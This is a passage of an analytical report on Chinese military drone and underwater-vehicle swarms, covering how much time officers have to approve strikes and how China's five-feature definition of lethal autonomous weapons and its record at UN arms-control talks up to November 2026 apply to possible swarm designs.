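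Duan's group has tested some of its ideas outdoors. Duan, Huo and Fan (2018), in *Flight Verification of Multiple UAVs Collaborative Air Combat*, describe a flight test of cooperative air combat inspired by hawks. Their keywords include a guidance vector field, a steering formula that gives each drone a direction to fly from wherever it is. The flight therefore supports the claim that real drones can follow hawk-like rules, but it offers little support for learned tactics. Justin Bradley, an American engineer quoted by Inbox.lv, says the main challenge is getting such algorithms to work on real drones in realistic combat.

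Learned tactics have one advantage for testing if the drones stop learning before takeoff, because engineers can test the same policy that will fly. A swarm that kept learning in combat might perform better by its tenth attack, but no one would have tested the tactics it was using by then. CETC says Chinese swarms can't yet fully learn in combat by themselves.

### The argument from speed

The argument for taking people out of these fights is that swarms move faster than people can decide. Suppose two swarms are two kilometers apart and closing at 100 meters a second, so that they will meet in 20 seconds. An officer who needs five seconds to approve each attack can approve four before then, even if the enemy has 40 drones. If the defenders' drones need the last five seconds to maneuver, the officer can approve only three. The Beihang test lasted 5.3 seconds, which would have allowed one approval.

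Zhang Dong makes a version of this argument for HG-STR. He says older methods take several seconds to reach a decision, during which a drone can fly nearly 600 meters blind, and that this delay is fatal in intense electronic combat. HG-STR takes 6.6 milliseconds. At 100 meters a second, a drone would cover 600 meters in six seconds, but only 66 centimeters in 6.6 milliseconds.

Zhang compares his software with older software, not with people. His reasoning seems to count against human approval too, because a person who takes five seconds is about as slow as the methods he rejects. But faster software also leaves more time for human approval. If the software uses six of the 20 seconds, the officer has 14 left, enough for two five-second approvals. If it uses almost none, the officer has time for three and nearly a fourth.

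The arithmetic also allows a human decision about the fight as a whole. In five seconds, an officer can approve attacking every drone that crosses a certain line. The officer can also set that rule an hour earlier, with exceptions for aircraft that might have people on board. The speed of the fight makes it impractical to approve 40 attacks one by one, so people have to set the rules beforehand, but it doesn't determine how broad those rules should be.

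### Where time is available

The argument is strongest for defense against drones, where there is little time to act and a mistake is less likely to kill anyone. The same reasons apply to air and missile defense, which Yuan Yun and his co-authors would hand to machines. The drones' approach is also evidence that they are attacking.

For attacks on the ground, there is often much more time. The table compares some invented cases, again with five seconds for each approval.

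| Target | What ends the time available | Time | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones closing at 100 meters a second from 2 kilometers | They arrive | 20 seconds | 4 |
| The same drones, detected at 10 kilometers | They arrive | 100 seconds | 20 |
| A launcher that takes five minutes to pack up | It drives away | 300 seconds | 60 |
| A bunker | The drones have fuel for 30 more minutes | 1,800 seconds | 360 |

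Detecting the attackers at 10 kilometers gives the officer five times as long to decide, so a better radar can partly substitute for a wider permission. With the launcher or the bunker, the officer could spend a minute on each of several pictures, though some cases, such as a launcher about to fire at a crewed aircraft, may leave only seconds.

An attacking swarm may also have to fight its way to the target. If defending drones meet it two kilometers from the bunker, it too is in a 20-second fight. That is a good reason to let it dodge and shoot back at drones without human approval, but not to let it choose a different building to bomb. An officer can give it permission to attack drones and a much narrower permission for everything else, and the software can enforce both.

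Keeping the permissions separate is harder if the software decides whether the swarm is attacking or defending. *Harris' Hawk and Pigeon Inspired Attack-Defense Decision Making*, a 2022 paper by He, Huo and colleagues from Duan's group, describes a similar arrangement in a simulation of armed drones. A "situation function" determines which side attacks and which defends, and each role has different tactics. If a real swarm worked this way, a change in one calculated number could switch the drones to attacking, even though their commander had approved fast decisions only for defense.

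HG-STR shows how the argument for speed can extend to slower tasks. Zhang justifies the software's speed by the pace of combat, but it also searches for targets and decides what to strike. According to HK01, experts who reviewed the work foresee swarms that lose contact with human command and still find and destroy all their targets. A search may take half an hour, in which case deciding in 6.6 milliseconds makes very little difference.

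### Who accepts the argument, and who worries

Chen Hanghui, a PLA scholar, predicted in 2016 that combat would become too fast for the human brain to cope with and that people would have to hand much of the decision-making to machines, according to Elsa Kania's 2017 study of Chinese military AI. In October 2024, a group of Chinese military theorists described a coming style of warfare with "unmanned systems as the main combat force" and swarms as the main way of fighting. According to Inbox.lv, they also compared AI with gunpowder, which China invented but which, in the view of many Chinese, other countries used more effectively as a weapon. The comparison is an argument for moving quickly, but it doesn't address who should approve a strike.

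Warnings are easier to find in general discussions of military AI than in the engineering papers. Gregory Allen, an American analyst, reported in 2019 that Chinese officials worried that military AI would make misperception and unintended escalation more likely. More recently, Ekonomim cited experts who fear that AI could get out of control on the battlefield, choose the wrong targets or make decisions that commanders can't understand. It doesn't give their names or nationality, so this isn't evidence of a Chinese debate. *PLA Daily*'s November 2026 warning about hidden uncertainty in the chain of command is better evidence, though it was about intelligent technology in general.

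The engineers do treat one source of escalation, misjudging the enemy's intent, as a technical problem. *A Review of the Research on UAV Swarm Confrontation under Incomplete Information* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides combat between swarms into assessing the situation, inferring the enemy's intent, planning tasks and maneuvering. It lists incomplete information among the field's unsolved challenges. Misjudging intent may lead to the loss of some drones in wartime, but it could start the shooting in a crisis.

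Suppose two countries' swarms patrol the same strait in peacetime, and each treats any drone approaching at more than 50 meters a second as an attacker. One drone speeds up to avoid a collision and happens to be heading toward the other swarm. That swarm fires, and the first fires back. Both have followed their rules correctly, and because each decision takes 6.6 milliseconds, they are fighting before anyone on the ground notices.

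The two governments could lower this risk by letting the drones dodge freely but requiring a person to approve the first shot. If the approach were a real attack from two kilometers away, a five-second approval would use up a quarter of the defenders' time.

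## Swarms of surface and underwater vessels

A swarm attacking ships should leave more time for human approval than a swarm fighting other drones, because ships move slowly. A freighter at 15 knots covers less than 80 meters in the ten seconds an officer might need to study a picture. But messages also travel slowly under water, which could use up some of the extra time.

### Radio above the water, sound below

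Surface boats can use radio, but seawater absorbs most radio waves within a few meters, so underwater drones depend mostly on sound, which travels a long way but carries little data. The table gives typical data rates and the time it takes to send 50 kilobytes, enough for a small picture or a short sonar recording.

| Link | Data rate | Time to send 50 kilobytes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
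| Sound, under water | 1 to 100 kilobits a second | 4 seconds to nearly 7 minutes | Slow and unreliable |
| Laser, under water | 10 to 20 megabits a second | A few hundredths of a second | Reaches about 100 meters and needs accurate aim |
| Short-range radio, on the surface | Under 1 megabit a second | At least 0.4 seconds | Weather and interference |
| Satellite, on the surface | Under 500 kilobits a second | At least 0.8 seconds | Delay and gaps in coverage |

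Sound travels at about 1,500 meters a second in seawater, so an acoustic message takes 10 seconds to cover 15 kilometers. Suppose an underwater drone at that distance detects a ship and sends an officer a 50-kilobyte sonar recording at 10 kilobits a second. The recording takes 40 seconds to send and another 10 to arrive. If the officer decides in 10 seconds and the reply takes 10 more, the drone receives the decision 70 seconds after it began sending. A freighter at 15 knots has moved about 540 meters by then, and the drone can probably still find it. The delay alone therefore doesn't prevent an officer from approving each strike.

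Continuous supervision is much harder. If a ship asks 40 underwater drones for a one-second status report and waits for each answer before asking the next drone, one round takes 14 minutes, compared with about 40 seconds by radio. The drones could save time by reporting on a schedule, but every report helps an enemy locate the drone that sent it. A drone can receive orders silently, so an officer could still order a hidden drone to stop, but wouldn't know whether the order had arrived.

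Surface craft pose a different problem because they can stay at sea long after officers give them permission to attack. Baird Maritime's *Hujinghao* describes a 500-tonne vessel, intended for the Chinese navy, that can sail without a crew and has a range of 4,000 nautical miles, or about two weeks at a steady 12 knots. If, before departure, officers authorized it to attack a class of targets and never renewed the permission, that permission could be two weeks old when the vessel used it. Satellite links make renewal easy in peacetime, but an enemy can jam them. Direct radio between small boats has a short range because the curve of the Earth blocks the signal beyond about 14 kilometers when both antennas are three meters high.

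### Formations, a test torpedo and a swimming pool

Xie, Tao and colleagues (2021) judged in *Research advances in the development status and key technology* that swarms of marine craft were moving from concept to practical use. Chinese organizations have publicized several quite different tests.

| Test | Who ran it | What the craft did | Military task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 small boats, publicized in 2018 | Yunzhou Tech, a private company in Zhuhai | Sailed in formation among islands | None shown |
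| A group of fast boats, publicized in 2021 | Yunzhou Tech | Surrounded another vessel and drove it away | Interception, without weapons |
| One underwater drone, tested in 2010 | Harbin Engineering University | Found a dummy submarine and fired an unarmed torpedo at it | Attack |
| 116 underwater drones, August 2026 | Northwestern Polytechnical University and Xi'an Tianhe Maritime Technologies | Followed a set route in a pool | None |

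Interception has since become a standard research problem. A Chinese review, *Cooperative Control and Game-Theoretic Methods of Multiple Unmanned Surface Vehicles*, lists intercepting and surrounding a target among the typical tasks of boat swarms. If the software surrounds the wrong boat, the mistake is fairly easy to reverse, since the swarm can let the boat go. In Yunzhou's test, the company supplied the intruder, so the swarm did not have to distinguish it from other vessels.

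The 2010 test is the most relevant to the choice of target. According to the South China Morning Post, which reported it in 2021 after the university published the results, the drone could recognize, follow and attack a submarine without human instructions. If so, software carried out every step from detection to launch. But the test used one drone, not a swarm, and the researchers had placed the dummy submarine there for it to find. They had authorized an attack on a class of targets in an area that, as far as is known, contained only one.

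The 2026 record is the largest test and has the least to do with combat. The team set it on August 29, though news sites were still covering it in November. SlashGear's *Chinese Team Earns New World Record Using A Swarm* reports that the drones entered the university's 50-by-20-meter pool one at a time, then traveled 500 meters in 34 minutes without human intervention, or about a quarter of a meter per second, well below walking pace. They followed a preset route and used cameras to correct their course.

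The Guinness title is for the most autonomous underwater vehicles "operating simultaneously," which doesn't require them to coordinate. With 116 drones in 1,000 square meters of water, each had less than nine square meters, so avoiding collisions was an achievement. But a drone can avoid its neighbors by camera, without exchanging messages, and cameras would work less well in coastal water, which is usually far murkier than a pool. Sound would also have crossed the pool in a thirtieth of a second, so the test didn't involve the delay that makes swarms difficult at sea.

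In *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm*, Hively (2026) calls the performance "much more than a gimmick." The university is more modest. According to the Russian newspaper *Moskovsky Komsomolets*, it describes stable, coordinated navigation by dozens or hundreds of underwater craft as a key problem for the field.

The organizers do have military connections. The company belongs to a private defense contractor, and the university is one of China's main centers of weapons research. The university's researchers also work on underwater attack. In *Modelling and simulation of distributed target allocation based on improved NSGA-II*, He, Chen and colleagues simulate how a group of underwater drones could divide up targets. They say the main measures of such a method are the quality of the assignment and the computing time. Under water, though, exchanging messages could take longer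 than computing the assignment. If drones 1.5 kilometers apart need 20 rounds of bidding to agree, the time sound takes to travel between them adds at least 20 seconds.

### The command ship

The 2022 article by Yue Lijun, Wang Fan and Zhao Chaoxian is the clearest Chinese proposal for commanding aerial, surface and underwater craft together. Yue and Zhao belong to a PLA unit. Wang is from the Jiangsu Automation Research Institute, which develops drones for the PLA and sponsors *Command, Control and Simulation*, the journal that published the article. The article is therefore a serious proposal from people close to the work, but it is not PLA doctrine.

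According to CNA's summary, the command ship that combines the craft's data would also direct helicopters, crewed ships, aerial drones, unmanned boats and underwater drones in a shared search. If an aerial drone photographed a vessel, an unmanned boat detected its radar signals and an underwater drone recorded the sound of its propeller, an officer on the command ship could compare the three clues, each of which may be ambiguous on its own.

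That makes the ship the natural place for the decision to fire, but neither CNA's summary nor the article's abstract says the decision is made there. The uncrewed craft's tasks include reconnaissance, minesweeping and firepower strikes, and the craft can work autonomously or in swarms alongside crewed platforms. An officer on the ship might approve each strike, or might only assign an area and leave the rest to the craft.

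The model depends on getting data to the ship, which is hardest for underwater drones. A drone 60 kilometers away may be unable to reach the ship by sound. A boat could relay messages between them, communicating with the underwater drone by sound and with the ship by radio through an aerial drone or a satellite. If the boat and the underwater drone are 1.5 kilometers apart, sound adds only one second each way. The navy could thus regain much of the supervision it loses under water, but it would have to keep a visible boat near a drone that is supposed to stay hidden.

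A later paper, Hu Kaiyang's *Design of Command and Control Architecture for Unmanned Vehicle Cluster Based on Edge Computing* (2024), proposes moving the command center of a boat swarm closer to the battlefield so that it can process information and react faster. Human control may improve if officers move forward with the command center, but if only the computers move, software on the boats gets the information first and officers receive only what the software passes on.

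### Defense against explosive boats

The war in Ukraine has made Chinese naval researchers think about how uncrewed boats could be used against their own side. Sun Feng (2024), in *Defense Strategy for Suicide Unmanned Surface Vessels Based on Sea and Air Unmanned Clusters*, proposes guarding important areas with many light boats and aerial drones. Sun, who works at the same institute as Wang Fan, wants these craft to be able to interact in simple ways and make decisions autonomously. They would confirm "suspicious" intruders quickly and strike as soon as they detect them.

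This puts the decision to fire much closer to the drones than the command-ship article does. The abstract doesn't mention an officer, and waiting for approval fits poorly with striking on detection. Still, "confirm" could include a person looking at a picture, and a slogan in an abstract is weak evidence of how the system would work.

Speed is also a weaker excuse at sea than in the air. *Cooperative navigation of cross-domain heterogeneous unmanned ship formation* (Xu and Wang, 2022) lists a Chinese unmanned boat with a top speed of 50 knots. If defenders detect a boat attacking at that speed from 10 kilometers away, they have about six and a half minutes before it arrives, enough for an officer to examine 38 pictures at ten seconds each. But a small boat is hard to detect among waves. If they first notice it at two kilometers, they have 78 seconds, enough for seven pictures. An officer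 could cope with a few attackers in that time, but not with the "wolf pack" that Sun envisions.

*Cooperative Countermeasure Strategy* (Liang Xiao et al., 2024) considers an even harder case, in which attacking aerial drones greatly outnumber the defending boats and drones. Its algorithm first uses a genetic search to find workable plans, then lets the defenders switch between groups until no switch would help. The simulation starts with known attackers, so it only covers which defenders engage which attackers. Letting software fire is easier to justify here than in Sun's case, because an incoming drone has nobody on board, while a suspicious boat may have a crew.

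### More independence under water

Navies have long accepted underwater weapons that fire without anyone's approval at the time, such as naval mines. An officer decides where to lay a mine, and it then explodes under whatever ship sets it off. One could see an underwater swarm as a moving minefield with better sensors, although a mine stays where it was laid, so ships can avoid the area if the navy announces it.

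Chinese authors accept that underwater craft must operate with little outside help. Yan Zheping and colleagues (2026), in *Review of multidisciplinary design optimization and development for large-scale UUVs*, treat autonomous control with weak sensing and communication as a central problem for large underwater drones, along with endurance and reliability. The craft need this autonomy to work at all, because one that waited for instructions about every current and fishing net would soon be lost. Letting a drone steer around such hazards doesn't commit anyone to letting it fire on its own.

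In *Underwater Attack–Defense Confrontation System and Its Future Development*, Xie Wei and colleagues (2019) recommend developing joint command and control under water, along with better sensing and navigation. This is some evidence that they do not think underwater weapons should operate entirely on their own.

These authors may call a swarm "autonomous" and still want a human to command it. In *Development Overview and Inspiration of Collaborative Application of Heterogeneous Unmanned Clusters at Sea* (2024), Sun Haiwen and colleagues at the navy's research institute called unmanned swarms "fully autonomous" and recommended decentralized ones. Two years earlier, another team led by Sun had written that drones fighting at sea need a command system for decisions and control. Sun may have changed his mind, but more likely "fully autonomous" describes how the craft cooperate and leaves room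 for a commander above them. Another 2024 review, *Maritime Manned/unmanned Collaborative Systems and Key Technologies*, lists the conflict between autonomy and controllability as a problem for the field and doesn't propose a separate rule for underwater craft.

There is fairly good evidence that Chinese naval authors accept more independence under water for navigation and search, mainly because they have little choice. The best evidence on the decision to fire is the 2010 test. It shows that one team was willing to build and try a weapon that makes that decision itself, which is more than any of the swarm flights show, but it doesn't show that the navy would send one into a busy strait.

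### Warships, freighters and fishing boats

Much of the traffic in a busy strait is civilian. Suppose a swarm passes 100 vessels, two of them enemy warships. If its software is as accurate as in the earlier launcher example, it flags on average 1.8 of the warships and mistakenly flags 4.9 other vessels, so nearly three-quarters of its flags are wrong.

Chinese work on recognition at sea mostly deals with detecting that an object is there, which comes before identifying it. *Progress and Challenges of Overwater Unmanned Systems* (Zhang Weidong et al., 2020) reviews methods for recognizing small, faint targets, largely for rescue and monitoring. *Development status and trend of autonomous operation for unmanned surface vehicle* (Cai and Li, 2022) lists limited awareness at sea and a low degree of automation in decisions among the difficulties facing unmanned boats. A method that finds a wooden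 boat in rough water is useful to a rescuer, who will help whoever is on board, but an attacker also has to know whose boat it is.

The abstracts of the naval papers don't mention merchant or fishing vessels. The closest they come is Sun Feng's category of "suspicious" intruders, which could easily include a trawler that drifts into a guarded area with a dead engine. The omission is a little surprising, since China's maritime militia uses fishing boats to support the navy. Chinese planners therefore know that a fishing boat may have a military role, and that an enemy could assume the same of innocent ones.

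An unmanned surface boat can easily check the identity of most large merchant ships by comparing the name and position they broadcast by radio with what its camera shows. The check can fail because small fishing boats often carry no transmitter and a warship can send a false identity. A submerged drone can't receive the broadcast, so it has to judge mostly by engine and propeller noise, and a freighter and a naval supply ship with similar engines may sound much alike. The command ship could identify the vessel by matching the sound to the broadcast, but requesting this would give away the drone's position.

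## China's position at the United Nations and the swarm designs

For more than ten years, governments in Geneva have discussed weapons similar to an underwater drone that fires at whatever it classifies as an enemy warship, with no officer able to stop it. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A group of government experts drafts proposals for the members, and China's papers to that group describe the weapons it would be willing to ban.

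### Five features of a weapon to ban

In December 2016, Chinese diplomats supported a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, modeled on the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people. Elsa Kania, writing for the American site Lawfare, noted that China's April 2018 position paper did not repeat this support. A few days later, China's delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban. Stop Killer Robots (2018), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, counted China among 26 states that supported one.

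The ban China proposed would have covered only the use of fully autonomous weapons, so states could still have developed and built them. According to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day China's delegation called for the ban.

The 2018 paper defined lethal autonomous weapons by five features. China repeated them, with nearly the same wording, in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022):

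1. **Lethality:** the weapon has a sufficient lethal charge and the means to use it.
2. **Autonomy:** there is an "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task."
3. **Impossibility of termination:** "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation."
4. **Indiscriminate killing:** the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets."
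5. **Evolution:** it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities further than people expected.

In 2018 China used the features to define all lethal autonomous weapons, but in 2022 it used them to define only the "unacceptable" ones. It wanted states to prohibit those and regulate the "acceptable" ones. A swarm that an officer can recall lacks the third feature, so it apparently wasn't a lethal autonomous weapon under the 2018 definition. Under the 2022 paper, it is an autonomous weapon that needs rules, although China would let each country choose its own.

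The 2022 wording leaves some doubt about whether a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. China wrote that the characteristics of such weapons "should include but not limited to" the five. This could mean that some other feature might also make a weapon unacceptable, or that a weapon needs these five and perhaps more. In the next paragraph, however, China suggests banning systems "with all of the five characteristics." It neither proposes nor rules out banning a weapon with only four.

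Few armies would want a weapon with all five characteristics, because it would kill regardless of target and nobody could stop it, so it would endanger the army that launched it. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks.

### Four swarms against the five features

The hypothetical swarm searching for launchers in the hills could work in at least four ways. An officer could approve each strike, approve a list of six launchers before the drones take off, or let the drones attack any launcher in the search area. In these three designs, the radio link works and the officer can recall the drones. The fourth design is like the third, except that jamming has cut the link and the drones keep attacking instead of turning back or circling. The drones do not learn in flight in any of the four designs.

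| Does the swarm have the feature? | Each strike approved | Approved list | Approved class in an area | Same search, link lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control in the whole process | No | Probably not | Probably not | Depends on when the process begins |
| No way to terminate | No | No | No | Depends on whether a blocked recall order counts |
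| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | No | No |
| Evolution | No | No | No | No |
| Number of features | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 to 3 |

China's proposed ban would cover none of the designs, because none has more than three of the features the ban requires. Different readings of "entire process" and "terminate" affect only how close the swarm without a link comes to being covered.

No design has the second feature if the process includes the officer's decision to approve a class of targets, because a person took part. If the process begins at launch, even the swarm that loses its link lacks the feature, which requires control to be absent for the entire process, because the officer had control until the jamming began. That swarm has the feature only if the process begins when the link fails, for example because each new search counts as a separate task.

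The "probably" in the table reflects a smaller doubt for the list and class designs. Neither design requires anyone to act after launch. Someone who considered only what happens after launch, and didn't count an unused option to recall the swarm as control, would say that both swarms have the second feature.

The drones in the last two designs may attack the crane truck, but they aren't indiscriminate in China's sense. They attack it because the software has labeled it a launcher, and they would leave alone a vehicle labeled "truck." One could argue that drones that can't recognize a surrendering crew attack regardless of *conditions*, but China lists conditions, scenarios and targets together, and these drones do distinguish between targets, though poorly.

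CETC's 2018 contest comes closer to the definition because it banned human intervention from takeoff to landing, which matches the second feature almost exactly. But the contest also penalized hitting a false target, so a swarm designed to win would not have had the fourth feature.

China's diplomats list evolution as the fifth feature of an unacceptable weapon, but CETC wants swarms to learn during operations. The two positions are compatible if the swarm learns only within limits its engineers have set, because the diplomats object to learning that exceeds human expectations. The diplomats also ask for more specific criteria for evolution, and without these it is hard to tell how much learning would be too much.

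### A recall order that jamming can block

The third feature, "no way to terminate", could refer to how engineers built the weapon or to what people can do with it at a given moment. A swarm without a link has the feature only in the second sense. The drones have a receiver and will obey a recall order if it arrives, so their design includes a way to stop them. But if jamming lasts ten minutes, the officer cannot stop them during that time, and they may destroy several vehicles.

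The wording favors the first reading, since "impossibility" is a strong word for an order that has failed to get through. A swarm whose permission to strike expires after five minutes is harder to classify, because its attack will end but nobody can stop it sooner.

China's standard for acceptable weapons is much stricter. They may have a high degree of autonomy, but they must be "always under human control," and people must be able to suspend them "at any time." During the jamming, the fourth swarm meets neither requirement, so it isn't acceptable. But it also lacks at least two of the five features of an unacceptable weapon. China's 2022 paper has no rule for a weapon that falls between the two categories.

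Designers could avoid the gap by having the drones stop attacking when they lose contact, because the officer would then have no attack to suspend. China doesn't ask for this in the paper.

"At any time" can't be entirely literal, because nobody can recall a diving drone in its last half second and an enemy may be able to jam any radio link. If acceptable weapons had to be immune to jamming, the swarm that searches for a class of targets would be unacceptable. China may mean only that people must be able to suspend the weapon under normal conditions, but jamming is normal in the wars that PLA authors describe.

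The working link doesn't settle whether the third design is acceptable either, because China also requires acceptable weapons to respect the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. An officer who checks each picture could reject many of the vehicles that the recognition software wrongly flags as targets, but a swarm with permission to attack the whole class would strike them unless someone intervened in time. This risk is a stronger objection to that design than anything in the list of five features.

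Some PLA authors would be stricter than the diplomats. Li Jiafu's rule for a human on the loop requires a person to intervene for a strike, while the 2022 paper seems to require only that a person be able to suspend the weapon.

China's position on reconnaissance drones is less clear. It argues that autonomy raises no humanitarian concerns when it is not part of the "killing chain," and gives these drones as an example, but two paragraphs later it lists observation as the first link in that chain. The rules could therefore exclude the swarm that directs long-range weapons in NUDT's landing plan because it only observes, or cover it because its observations determine what those weapons hit.

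### Statements and votes since 2022

In October 2024, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated that weapon systems using AI should remain under human control. A year later, in its *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), it called for restraint in developing such weapons and supported a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature." It wanted states to agree first on a working definition and on what the rules would cover. The ministry didn't specify any other conditions or a date.

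China usually explains its caution by saying that states have to balance humanitarian concerns against "legitimate military security needs," the phrase it used in its *Working paper* (2025) to the treaty's members. It also stressed decisions by consensus in that paper. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China and the United States both declined to join a looser commitment, a declaration at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, although the Chinese delegation spoke there of "human-centered military artificial intelligence."

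Outside the CCW, a committee of the UN General Assembly has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In December 2024, the full Assembly adopted that year's text by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists China among the countries that abstained. The resolution set up consultations outside the expert group. China considers the CCW the best forum for the subject, and may have abstained more for that reason than because it objected to rules.

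The Assembly adopted the next resolution in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists the original co-sponsors, and China isn't one of them. The UN's library record for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) names China as an additional sponsor, but it also names Russia, which voted against such resolutions in 2024 and 2026. This list of additional sponsors is probably a mistake, so it is poor evidence that China had changed its position.

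In October 2026, 163 states voted in a UN committee for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea as the five that voted against. China therefore voted in favor, abstained or didn't vote.

China also did not join the United States and Russia in opposing a separate resolution on military AI in December 2025. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists five countries against that resolution and five abstaining, and China is in neither group. China's record is more open to international rules than the American or Russian one, but its only clear vote on autonomous weapons among those covered here is an abstention.

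### The expert group's text of September 2026

Unlike China's five features, a draft in the expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. On September 4, 2026, the group agreed on a final report by consensus. Italy's disarmament delegation (2026) described this as agreement by all 128 member states on the basic elements for defining such weapons and their use.

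According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said shortly before the report's adoption that the new definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished between approving a specific group of targets picked out by the attack's planners, such as a particular enemy formation, and approving a class of targets and letting the system determine which objects to attack. A system that chooses within a class still meets the definition.

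This reading separates the four designs much more sharply than China's does. The swarm with six listed launchers is probably outside the definition because officers chose those targets. Both swarms that search for a class of targets are inside it, with or without a link. The swarm that waits for approval of each strike is outside it if it can't attack without that approval. But if changing a setting would let it attack without approval, it may be capable of choosing its own targets. The chair's explanation would then seem to include it, even if its officers never changed the setting.

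A weapon that falls under the definition can still be legal. The report contains elements for a possible future agreement, including a requirement for control and human judgment, but states haven't decided whether these elements will be binding. They also disagree about what the elements require. Turkey stated for the record that it accepted the text on the understanding that constant direct human control isn't necessary, and that one paragraph permits autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorized. Under that reading, a country could accept the report and still use a swarm that searches for a class of targets.

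China welcomed the report the following week. In the transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, China's delegate supported developing rules for new technologies within the treaty and asked for further work under a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus. Russia's delegate also welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. He didn't name them, so his complaint doesn't show whether China was one of them.

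### What the review conference decided

The conference began on November 16, 2026, and ended in the early hours of November 21. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that its members gave the expert group two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the result a "significant achievement," while the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

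Before the conference, Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations. Activists blamed the weaker outcome on military powers such as Russia and the United States, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They may have been right, but under consensus rules a country content with a weak text doesn't need to object if others already are. In September China had asked for a mandate that every member could accept, and it got roughly that.

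The mandate doesn't commit China to a ban defined by its own five features or to a broader one. Like any other member, China can still block the final text in 2028.

### Loophole or warning

Skeptics think China has defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that the ban would barely restrict it. In Lawfare, Kania wrote that the 2018 paper characterized autonomous weapons "very narrowly, with many exclusions." An interview study quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online forum post, likewise found that the definition sets "an extremely high threshold" for regulation. The comparison with the four designs supports the skeptics, because nearly every swarm that PLA authors describe looks for particular kinds of target, which is enough to keep it outside the proposed ban.

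Seven European governments, including France and Germany, also proposed a narrow ban, covering weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command," according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*. A swarm that loses its link after a commander has launched it still has a responsible chain of command, so it might escape that ban too. The proposals differ more on the weapons that would remain legal. The Europeans wanted states to commit to appropriate human control over them, whereas China would let each country choose its own measures in light of its "national situation."

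Chinese delegates interviewed for the study rejected the word "narrow." They argued that rapid technical progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. They said China wants to ban these dangerous weapons before anyone fields them, as states did with blinding lasers, and leave time to work out rules for other autonomous weapons.

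This explains why China would want a ban, but not why the ban should cover only weapons with all five features. A weapon with no human oversight, like the one the delegates warned about, would have the second feature and perhaps the third. But China's proposal wouldn't cover it if it could tell a launcher from a truck and didn't learn in flight.

In its 2022 paper, China defends its position on more practical grounds, arguing that a broader discussion will produce more disagreement and could make any result harder to reach. It also argues that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defenses and restrict peaceful uses of the same technology. The review conference partly supports the point about disagreement, since even a large majority could not secure negotiations on a binding treaty. But Russia opposes any new restrictions, so a narrower proposal might have failed as well.

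The strongest evidence for China's sincerity is that it accepted the expert group's report in September 2026. If China had mainly wanted to keep swarms out of the discussion, it could have blocked a definition that includes swarms searching for a class of targets. However, accepting the report committed China to little, because the text isn't binding. Chinese diplomats may sincerely fear uncontrollable weapons, and the PLA may also find their definition convenient.

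A rule on what drones do when they lose contact would test China's position better. If drones had to stop attacking whenever nobody could reach them, they would meet China's standard that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon "at any time." But the PLA would have to give up strikes by swarms that have lost contact, and CETC's engineers present the ability to complete a mission with "zero signal" as one of their product's strengths.
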